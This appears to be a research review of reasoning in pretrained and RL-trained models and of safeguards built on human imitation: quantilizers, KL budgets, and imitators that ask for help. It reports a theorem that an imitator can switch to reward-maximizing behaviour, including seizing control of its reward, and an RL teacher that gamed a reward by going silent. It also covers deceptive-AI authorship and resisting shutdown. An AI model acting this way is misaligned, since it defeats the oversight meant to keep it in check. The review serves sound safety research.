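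Even a model trained specifically to predict human choices can differ from people. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compares models with 46 people at a game that involves gathering evidence before making a guess. The best possible player would gather enough evidence to guess correctly 68% of the time. People gathered enough to be right about 66.5% of the time, while two versions of Centaur, a model trained on records of psychology experiments, gathered enough for about 61% and 59%. Most of the other models were trained to follow instructions. These also scored lower than people, but their scores are weak evidence about purely pretrained models.

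### Many attempts at one problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, one try nearly always fails, but 256 tries succeed 92% of the time. In practice, researchers draw a larger number n of answers, count the correct ones, c, and work out the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one:

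pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, with one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

This measure suits pretrained models because their answers vary a lot and often have formatting errors. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, two such models could solve difficult tasks without worked examples, even when few of their answers succeeded.

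Pass@k depends only on the finished answer, so a good start doesn't raise the score. It also covers a narrow range of improbability. For 256 tries to have an even chance of at least one success, each try must have about a 1 in 370 chance, or 8.5 bits. For 1,024 tries, the figure is about 1 in 1,500, or 10.5 bits. A problem with a one-in-a-trillion chance per try would have a pass@1,024 of about one in a billion, which in an experiment would look the same as zero.

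### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve a pretrained model's reasoning. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This might teach the model solutions it would never have produced otherwise, or only make it produce more reliably the solutions it already produced occasionally.

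Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single try, but the originals caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then usually passed them. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average scores, at successive points in training, on 821 competition problems that were not in the training set.

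| Training steps | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

If every problem had started with the same 10.2% chance of being solved per try, the model would have solved practically all of them in 256 tries. It solved only 69.1%, so its chance of success must have differed widely between problems. Training nearly tripled the average success rate, mostly by making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

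The loss of range was much smaller than the gain in reliability, and it didn't always happen. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and on the same problems, models trained with three of them matched or very slightly beat the original model at 256 tries. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the original model solved 23 at least once and the trained one solved 19, all among those 23. In one group of programming problems, though, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.

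A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, especially with many tries, but lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the original model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. Of 25 problems from a school-level set, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning. Of 6 AIME problems, 5 did, leaving out one unclear case.

They also measured how likely the original model was to write what the trained model wrote. They took two AIME problems, had each model answer each one 16 times, and calculated the perplexity of all the answers under the original model. The trained model's answers were among those with the lowest perplexity, which suggests the original would readily write them. However, two problems are a very small sample, and because perplexity is an average, an answer can have low perplexity even if it contains a rare step.

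The training method may explain this limit. In these experiments, the model made eight attempts at each problem in a training step. A solution with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt appears in about 0.8% of such groups, and training can't reward a solution that never appears. Yue and colleagues found that 32 attempts per problem preserved slightly more of the model's range. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend its range, because the stronger model supplied the solutions.

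By contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of reasoning a model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for a curriculum, which gives the model problems in a planned order. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what it could do at the start.

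Solomonoff's training sequences show how a curriculum could do this. Suppose a problem needs two ideas, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, so that the model solves it once in a million tries. If training on an easier problem raises the chance of the first idea to 1/2, the model will solve the hard problem once in 2,000 tries, and a large training run will sometimes reward a solution. The pretrained model would then limit the size of each step but not how far a series of steps could go. Someone still has to supply the easier problem and a way to check its answer.

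### Getting the gains by sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much of the same improvement without any training. Their method makes the pretrained model more likely to produce whole answers that already had a high probability. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With a power of 4, an answer that was ten times as likely as another becomes 10,000 times as likely.

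Favouring likelier complete answers differs from favouring the likeliest token at each step. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. Opening A has a 40% chance and always leads to the same answer. Opening B has a 60% chance and leads to three answers, each with a 20% chance overall. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, which favours B more strongly than before. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives 0.16 for A's one answer and 0.04 for each of B's three, or 0.12 in all. This favours A, which leads to the likeliest complete answer even though B is the likelier first step.

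The method works by revision because no computer can list every possible answer. It picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and then keeps or drops the new version using a rule that favours more likely text. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Favouring more likely tokens at each step, without revision, reached 69.0%. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, the revision method scored 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%. Karan and Du estimate that the revision method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

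These results support the view that a pretrained model can do more than a single answer suggests. They are weaker evidence that it can reach a breakthrough, because the method makes unlikely answers even less likely. This helps with exam problems, where correct reasoning tends to have high probability under the model, but it would make a very improbable solution harder to get.

### A few words that matter

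*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a trained model's probabilities for the next token differed from the original model's at every position in the trained model's answers. The probabilities barely differed at more than 98% of positions after training with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, which allows larger changes and has no penalty for moving away from the original. Chen, Li and Zou (2026) had also found, using a different measure, that training changes only a small share of tokens.

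Meng and colleagues tested how much these few positions matter by having the original model write answers but letting the trained model pick the token wherever the two differed by more than a set amount. They also did the reverse. The table shows the results for AIME 2024, counting only the replacements that changed the token.

| Main writer | Tokens replaced per answer | Share of tokens | Score before | Score after |
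|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with SimpleRL's choices | 38 | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, with the original's choices | 29 | 5% | 26% | under 8.3% |
| Original, with DAPO's choices | 280 | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO, with the original's choices | 173 | 10.1% | 45% | under 8.5% |

The replacements were mostly tokens the original model might well have chosen. Where the models differed, the trained model's first choice was among the original's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. About 5% of these first choices had less than a 1% chance in the original model under DAPO, and almost none did under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues add that these rare exceptions may matter, since DAPO, the stronger method, had more of them.

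This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the first view's claim, and it supports the claim for exam problems. Better answers came from a series of choices that were each fairly likely. But many of the decisive choices replaced one token with another that seemed interchangeable to a human reader, even though the reasoning afterwards went differently. A person supervising the work could not have recognised progress token by token.

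Fairly likely choices can also add up to a large departure from the original model. Suppose training makes a model always pick, at 38 positions, a token that the original model would have picked a quarter of the time. Each choice adds 2 bits, so the KL divergence for the answer is 76 bits. If the original model solved the problem 8% of the time, a trained model could solve it every time with a divergence of 3.6 bits. Training can therefore move a model much further from its base distribution than success requires.

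### How errors build up

If a model never corrects a mistake and gets 99% of its steps right, its chance of a perfect run falls below a half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small improvements in step accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible, even when that accuracy already looks almost perfect.

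One experiment used a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn, it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

The success rate per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors these answers contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models handled a long history of answers better, but were still less accurate when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from training on text prediction, since the most likely continuation of error-filled work is more error-filled work.

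In terms of the chain rule, one bad step lowers the probability that later steps will be good. A model that imitates text could be doing so accurately here, because a notebook full of mistakes probably belongs to a careless researcher. This would still be a problem for anyone hoping that good steps will stay likely. The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering, which stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. In other models, deleting the earlier turns reduced the effect.

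Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, removed almost all of the history. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would be expected to fail within about a hundred moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, which saw only what it needed for that move. They had the model answer repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and they discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting.

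If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives an error rate of about one in a million per move and a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Without voting, a perfect run at p = 0.99 has a surprisal of about 15,200 bits. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error using a relatively small model.

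This demonstrates the arithmetic behind Simon's safe, with agreement among samples in place of the click. But voting works only if the right answer is likely at each step and no wrong answer is more likely, as Meyerson and colleagues say. In Dunbar's genetics experiment, more students settled on the gene with no role than found inhibition, so a vote would have favoured the wrong answer. Voting also removes unusual ideas, including good ones. And the puzzle came with its steps defined, whereas choosing the steps is much of the work in research.

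### Testing a constant failure rate

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to a given level. It measures a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate would fall exponentially with the length of the task, and the 80% and 50% horizons would have a fixed ratio:

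ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, so the agent failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts.

One possible explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent's chance of success halves every 20 minutes on half of the tasks and every 2,000 minutes on the other half. The failure rate is constant within each group, but across all tasks the 80% horizon is about 15 minutes and the 50% horizon about 100, a ratio of 0.15. An agent that has worked for an hour without a fatal mistake is probably on one of the easier tasks, so its chance of getting through the next minute without one is higher than it was at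 the start. Multiplying together the average success rate for each minute of a long project would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of completing it.

The same pattern could arise if some tasks, whatever their length, contain a step the agent almost never gets right. METR's two numbers are consistent with both explanations.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a trained agent, and the models in the running-total and Towers of Hanoi experiments were also trained beyond text prediction. Their success rates measure how reliably such systems carry out a task, not how likely a person, or a model kept close to human behaviour, would be to take a given step.

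### From exam problems to research

Exam problems and puzzles are useful for studying how step probabilities multiply, because a program can check every answer, but they are a poor guide to how large those probabilities are in a breakthrough. Someone has already chosen the question, as in the psychologists' replications, and has usually made sure it has an answer and published many similar questions with solutions. A result that pretrained models reach within a thousand tries also has a surprisal of about ten bits or less, so these studies can't show how such models do on results with a surprisal of forty bits.

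*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to real research. The team took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. It couldn't look up the answer because the papers weren't public. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

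The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They said that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence and that the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled. One paper's highest mark was 3 out of 4, for originality.

The first steps seem to have been fairly likely. The agents proposed directions that closely resembled those of the original authors, but dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially. Within ten hours, both had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Soares was worried about steps like backing up from a failed plan.

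The agents failed to notice problems, and they also responded poorly to criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. An agent that can recognise a bad result still needs a reasonable chance of producing a better one, and retrying doesn't help if it keeps making the same kind of change.

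Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent framework, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had been trained extensively, so their failure doesn't show that a close imitator of the original authors would have stopped at the same points.

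## Whether an imitator stays human-like after unprecedented results

A model of human behaviour learns from situations that people have already been in. If an agent built on such a model succeeds at research, it will eventually get results that nobody has seen before, and there will be no record of what people do next. The model will still give each possible next step a probability, but a high probability may no longer mean that a person would be likely to take that step.

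### Variation and ignorance

Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that a chemist will heat a strange new compound. This could mean that one chemist in ten would heat it. It could also mean that all chemists would make the same choice, with a 10% chance that they would all heat it and a 90% chance that none would. In familiar situations, the training data mostly remove this second kind of uncertainty, so the probabilities mainly reflect real variation between people. After an unprecedented result, much more of the probability may come from the model's ignorance of what people would do.

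The difference matters when an agent selects among the model's predictions. If heating the compound ranks highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will heat it every time. If one chemist in ten would have done so, the agent has made a human action ten times as likely, which its guarantee allows. If no chemist would have, the guarantee still holds relative to the model, but not relative to real chemists.

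Variation is also hard to define, because a predictor that knew enough about one chemist might be nearly certain what she would do, which would leave a quantilizer nothing to choose from. One suggested remedy is to vary her starting conditions slightly, such as the room temperature or the words she has just been thinking of, and see how her choices change. An action would then count as human if she could easily have taken it under these slightly different conditions.

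Training a model to predict people doesn't remove the problem. It penalises the model heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something they never do. Suppose people never take a certain action and the model gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. The KL divergence of people from the model is only 0.0014 bits. An agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of about 10 bits from the model, but an infinite one from people. Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent can therefore stay close to a good model of people without staying close to people themselves.

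### A cheap switch to inhuman behaviour

They also prove a stronger result about an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff's method of prediction. The imitator considers every computer program that might be producing the human actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and it gains weight when it predicts well. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

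Now suppose that something happens for the first time, such as Alice decoding the last neuron in a network. Call this event E. For every program that imitates people, there is a longer one that imitates them until E and then pursues some score as effectively as it can. The proof compares the two:

1. The longer program needs at most D extra bits, which describe E, the score, a target level of success and a search for actions that reach it. It therefore starts with at least 2⁻ᴰ times the weight of the original.
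2. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data can change the ratio between their weights.
3. Every program has a longer twin of this kind, so when E happens the twins together hold at least 2⁻ᴰ of the total weight.
4. From then on, all the twins follow the same near-optimal policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᴰ times the probability that this policy gives it.

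If π is the policy's probability for a sequence of actions and ξ is the imitator's, then

log₂ (π / ξ) ≤ log₂ (1 / 2⁻ᴰ) = D

The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio, so it can't exceed D bits either. The 2024 text gives the limit as D / log 2, which is looser than the proof requires. An agent with a KL budget of D bits can therefore switch to the near-optimal policy after E, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

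A near-optimal policy is dangerous if the score is flawed. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent scored on the total reward it receives, which it could maximize by taking control of the process that determines its reward.

More training data hardly helps. It makes the imitator better at predicting people in situations they have been in, but D grows only as the simplest events happen and leave more complicated ones still to come. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, reaching the trillionth time step is a new event with a very short description. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent can also wait for a suitable event, because it uses none of its budget while it behaves exactly like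 the imitator.

This weakens one defence of quantilizers, that a human-imitation prior might assign almost no probability to a short and devastating strategy. After a simple unprecedented event, the idealised imitator assigns such a strategy a probability of at least 2⁻ᴰ. A quantilizer with q ≤ 2⁻ᴰ would then choose only plans that score about as well as that strategy or better.

How much this matters in practice depends on D, which includes the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. Cohen and colleagues call this code small but don't give a figure. In an ordinary programming language, it would take hundreds of characters, or thousands of bits, far more than the 40 bits an agent needs to reach a one-in-a-trillion result reliably. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a 40-bit budget is dangerous. A model trained on human writing might need fewer bits, because it has already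 learned what it means to pursue a goal single-mindedly.

Capping total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. With a cap of 1%, an agent could copy people 99% of the time and do something catastrophic the other 1%, even if people never do it and the model of them is perfect. A finite KL budget at least rules out anything to which the model assigns zero probability.

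### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, trained only to predict text. The model wrote a student's side of a conversation. An agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side, with the same model as its base distribution. The agent got more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as sounding more positive.

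The agent had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. A nat is the unit of surprisal under natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the budgets were 14.4 and 28.9 bits. Cohen and colleagues report three training runs with the larger budget and three with the smaller, after dropping a fourth that earned much less reward.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget early on to establish the silence, and continuing it used very little more. It also used some of the budget to switch from double to single spacing, which let it fit more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher used almost all of it trying to maintain the silence, but couldn't do so reliably.

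Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the first of each pair.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against the original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

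Once the conversation contained several empty turns, each further empty turn was likely under a model of human text, although real teachers hardly ever ignore a student for a whole conversation. Similarly, in the running-total experiment, a history full of errors made further errors more likely.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly doesn't respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent probably differed more from the people who wrote the training data than it did from the model. Their guess is plausible, but they didn't measure how often real teachers stay silent.

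The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem's argument requires behavior that is simple because it is optimal. The teacher's silence was simple and probably earned the most reward available, but it wasn't simple for that reason. No unprecedented event triggered the silence, and Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025, Cohen and colleagues still describe the systems of the time as too weak to show the failure exactly.

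One reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggested checking whether an agent's behaviour looks normal at several scales, for example in a summary as well as token by token. A summary of the silent conversation would immediately look odd. But this check needs a reliable model of what normal summaries look like, and after an unprecedented result that model has the same gap in its data.

### Who the model thinks is writing

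A model can also give high probabilities to inhuman steps because it has inferred that the author isn't human. Its training text comes from many kinds of author, so to predict the next line well it has to infer from the earlier lines who is writing.

Suppose the model starts with a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) credence that a non-human author, such as a more capable AI, wrote a research notebook. The work in the notebook so far has a probability of 10⁻² if the author is non-human, but only 10⁻⁹ if the author is human. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the author is non-human become

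10⁻⁶ × (10⁻² / 10⁻⁹) = 10

or 10 to 1. If a non-human author would take a certain next step 90% of the time and a human only once in a thousand, the model gives that step a probability of about 82%. The step looks likely only because the model no longer expects a person to take it.

Earlier work can suggest a non-human author without containing anything very strange. Suppose a person would take the best step half the time at each stage, and a non-human author would take it every time. Each good step then doubles the odds in favour of the non-human author. If those odds start at one in a million, they are about even after twenty good steps and about a million to one after forty. If the non-human author takes the best step only three quarters of the time, the odds after forty good steps are still 11 to 1. The bad steps in an ordinary person's notebook would keep shifting the odds back towards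 a human author. Discarding bad steps makes a breakthrough reachable, but it also removes that evidence and so makes the record look less human.

The result depends on which other authors the model assigns probability to. Suppose it initially assigns 10⁻⁴ to an exceptionally able person who is as likely as the AI to produce the work in the first example. After that work, it assigns about 99% to that person being the author. Real experimental results shouldn't count as evidence about the author, but a model given only text may be unable to distinguish them from invented ones.

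Jermyn raised this possibility in his 2022 discussion of quantilizers. A quantilizer built on a language model could produce better biology by imitating a more capable biologist than any now alive, a living one on the best day of her career, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. The more samples the quantilizer draws before choosing one, the more chances it has to find such an AI. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, Jermyn and other AI safety researchers developed the same worry about predictive models in general, that a model that has to continue work beyond human ability may predict that an AI wrote it.

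One reader suggested that Jermyn could avoid this by moving from ordinary human performance to far better performance in small stages. Jermyn thought this might be better than asking for superhuman work directly, but he didn't find it very comforting. He thought a continuous path could well lead from a typical human to a very dangerous model, with no sudden jump to serve as a warning.

There is some evidence that models infer what kind of author they are imitating. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, discussed experiments in which a model trained on bad code began to behave badly in other ways too. He tentatively interprets this as the model picking up the character of someone who would write such code. Those experiments involved further training, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model responds to surprising results in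 a prompt.

### Imitation without an optimizer

Cohen and Hutter, two of the researchers behind the theorem, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that imitation alone is probably safe. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of any human, whereas training pushes an advanced imitator towards being a good one.

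Cohen and Hutter reject the argument that an imitator might learn to pursue goals optimally because "do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". They reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and that a model in which people behave like people nearly everywhere, but like perfect optimizers in a few special situations, would be needlessly complicated.

This is consistent with the theorem, even though programs of that kind cause the problem there, because those programs carry little weight. If D were 40, the programs in the proof would account for about a trillionth of the imitator's behaviour after the event, and someone who just ran the imitator would almost never notice them. They become dangerous when an agent searches the imitator's predictions for whatever scores best.

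They also doubt that an imitator would come to treat its own actions as part of a story about a superintelligent AI. People on Earth really did produce its data, so it has no reason to favor such a story unless somebody starts one. Even then, it would be imitating a human author, and a human who writes about an AI taking over the world doesn't know how to take over the world.

This reply is strongest when people wrote everything in the record, and weaker if the training data include AI-written text or an agent has already selected the earlier steps. In either case, "a human wrote this" may be false, and a good predictor might detect that.

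### Asking a person when the hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. The imitator keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the person it imitates. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

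For example, suppose it has two credible hypotheses about what a chemist will do next:

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Stop work | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Heat the compound | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask the chemist | | | 30% |

As long as the true hypothesis about the chemist stays in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she would. It therefore gives zero probability to any action she would never take, and an agent with a finite KL budget can't take that action, however well it scores. Cohen and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that any agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person it imitates. The designers can make the chance of ever losing the true hypothesis as small as they like by keeping enough unlikely hypotheses in the set.

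The drawback is the number of questions the imitator may have to ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who picks four features of a restaurant for each of three fussy clients, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about her tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked her an average of about 487 questions, on roughly 4% of the approximately 12,300 occasions when a client needed a restaurant. No client left in any of the 20 runs. They also proved that the chance of asking tends to zero over time.

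In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the work, one reader described a case in which each question rules out only one wrong hypothesis. With a million equally likely hypotheses, the imitator might need about a million questions, compared with about 20 if each question ruled out half of them. Cohen replied that the million-question case was unrealistic because most wrong hypotheses would make mistakes early and be ruled out together.

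Another reader proposed a rule that should need fewer questions. It assumes that the designers can cap the total prior weight of dangerous hypotheses. When choosing between two actions, the imitator goes ahead without asking if the hypotheses favouring one action outweigh the others by more than that cap, because the dangerous hypotheses alone couldn't account for the lead. The number of questions then depends mainly on the ratio of the dangerous hypotheses' prior weight to the true one's. The first reader accepted the calculation for people who behave predictably, but thought that this ratio might be enormous.

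Nobody can run the full method on a realistic problem, because it would have to track far too many hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method that would use cautious but plausible hypotheses to cap the chance of harm and reject risky actions. It also leaves open how to turn the theory into a practical safeguard.

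Credible hypotheses differ most in their predictions after an unprecedented result, so the imitator is most likely to hand the decision back to a person at an awkward time for research. It could still do a lot of the ordinary work, but human researchers would have to choose the steps that follow a real surprise. They may not know what to do either, but a human would at least be making the choice.

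### Fresh human data after each result

Developers could show each new result to several researchers, record what they would do next, and update the imitator on their answers, without waiting for it to request input. This would reduce the imitator's uncertainty about how people respond to that result.

Theory also supports collecting data along the imitator's own path. If an imitator has an error rate ε in situations that people normally reach, one error can lead it to a situation they wouldn't have reached, where it makes more errors. In their review of earlier work, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give T²ε as the resulting limit on its errors over T actions. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed that a better training procedure can reduce this limit to Tε if mistakes are roughly recoverable. With 100 actions and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the limits are 10 errors and 0.1 errors. Both limits assume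 that the task can be restarted many times, but a result is unprecedented only the first time it is achieved.

Confirming that a step is likely takes much less fresh data than showing that it is rare. If half of all researchers would take a step, ten answers will almost certainly include it. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one researcher in 1,000 would take it, the developers would need about 3,000 answers without it. There may be far fewer than 3,000 researchers who know enough to answer.

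### How human-like an AI needs to be

An AI may be safe without behaving exactly like a person. In his talk, Carlsmith argued that an AI with strange motives will behave oddly in some new situations, but that this leads to disaster only if it happens in situations that matter and the behaviour is catastrophic. He compared such an AI to image classifiers, which can mistake a carefully altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus but do reasonably well on most new pictures.

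A member of the audience objected that a classifier doesn't search, and that an AI that searches hard for the best option is much more likely to find one of the rare cases in which its judgement goes wrong. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reason for concern. The silent teacher is a small example, because the original model would rarely have gone silent by itself, but the agent found silence by optimizing for reward.

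Carlsmith's preferred safeguard is an AI that simply refuses certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown, the way an honest person refuses to lie. He hopes that small errors in such a rule would matter less than small errors in a goal the AI pursues to the limit. He acknowledges that an AI with long-term aims might look for a way around the rule, so the rule would also have to cover nearby alternatives.

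A rule of this kind would let an AI use unusual methods, which is hard for an agent kept close to human behaviour. One reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues said keeping an AI close to human behaviour works only until someone wants it to do what people can't. Another said he might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if some of its steps wouldn't make sense for him to take.

Accurate imitation doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Carlsmith pointed out that no human has ever been in an AI's position, and that some precautions people might take with an AI would be wrong to impose on a person. A model that correctly predicted how a person would react to those precautions might resist them.

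## Whether a limit on each step also limits the whole

Suppose the model of human behaviour is accurate everywhere, even after results that nobody has seen before. An agent could still stay close to human behaviour at every step and end up far from it over a whole project, because small departures multiply.

### How a quantilizer's bound grows

A quantilizer makes any single action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Suppose it makes n choices in a row, each time picking from the best fraction q of what a person might do next. The world's results have the same probabilities for the quantilizer as for people, so for any complete path

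P(path, quantilizer) ≤ (1/q)ⁿ × P(path, base distribution)

The same factor limits the chance of a disaster, which is the sum over all the paths that lead to one.

With q = 1/2, a single choice can at most double a disaster's probability, for example from 10⁻¹² to 2 × 10⁻¹². Over 100 choices the maximum factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which raises the upper bound on that probability to about 10¹⁸. The bound already exceeds 1 by the 40th choice, so from then on it rules nothing out.

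An agent can really do this much damage. Suppose a disaster happens only if someone makes forty particular choices in a row, and a person has a 50% chance of making each one. People then cause the disaster in about one in 1.1 trillion projects. If the quantilizer's score puts each of those choices in the better half, the quantilizer makes all forty and causes the disaster every time. Selecting at each step can therefore make a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe likely in the same way that it makes a one-in-a-trillion breakthrough likely.

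To limit the total factor over 100 equal choices to 1,000, the designers would have to set q to about 0.93. At each step the agent could then reject only the worst 7% of what a person might do.

Another option, which Carey uses, is to treat a task with many steps as a single choice among complete policies, where a policy specifies what to do in every situation that might come up. The 1/q bound then covers the whole episode, however long it is, but the agent loses the advantage of testing steps separately.

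### Why a KL budget is weaker than a ratio cap

A quantilizer caps the ratio of its probabilities to people's, while a KL budget caps only the average logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergences of successive steps add up, as surprisals do, so a budget of 0.1 nats per step allows 10 nats over 100 steps.

Suppose an agent has 10 nats for a whole episode, and a disaster has probability b under the base distribution. To make the disaster as likely as possible, the agent should move probability from harmless paths to disastrous ones and change nothing else, because any other change would use up part of the budget. If the disaster's new probability is p, the divergence is

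KL = p ln(p / b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − b))

For b = 10⁻¹², this reaches 10 nats when p is about 0.39. The disaster contributes 0.386 × ln(0.386 / 10⁻¹²), or 10.3 nats, and the harmless paths contribute −0.3.

The corresponding ratio cap is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under that cap the disaster's probability can't exceed 22,000 × 10⁻¹², or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The table compares the two limits for disasters of different rarity.

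| Probability under the base distribution | Highest probability with a KL budget of 10 nats | Highest probability with a ratio cap of e¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.39 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 0.19 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

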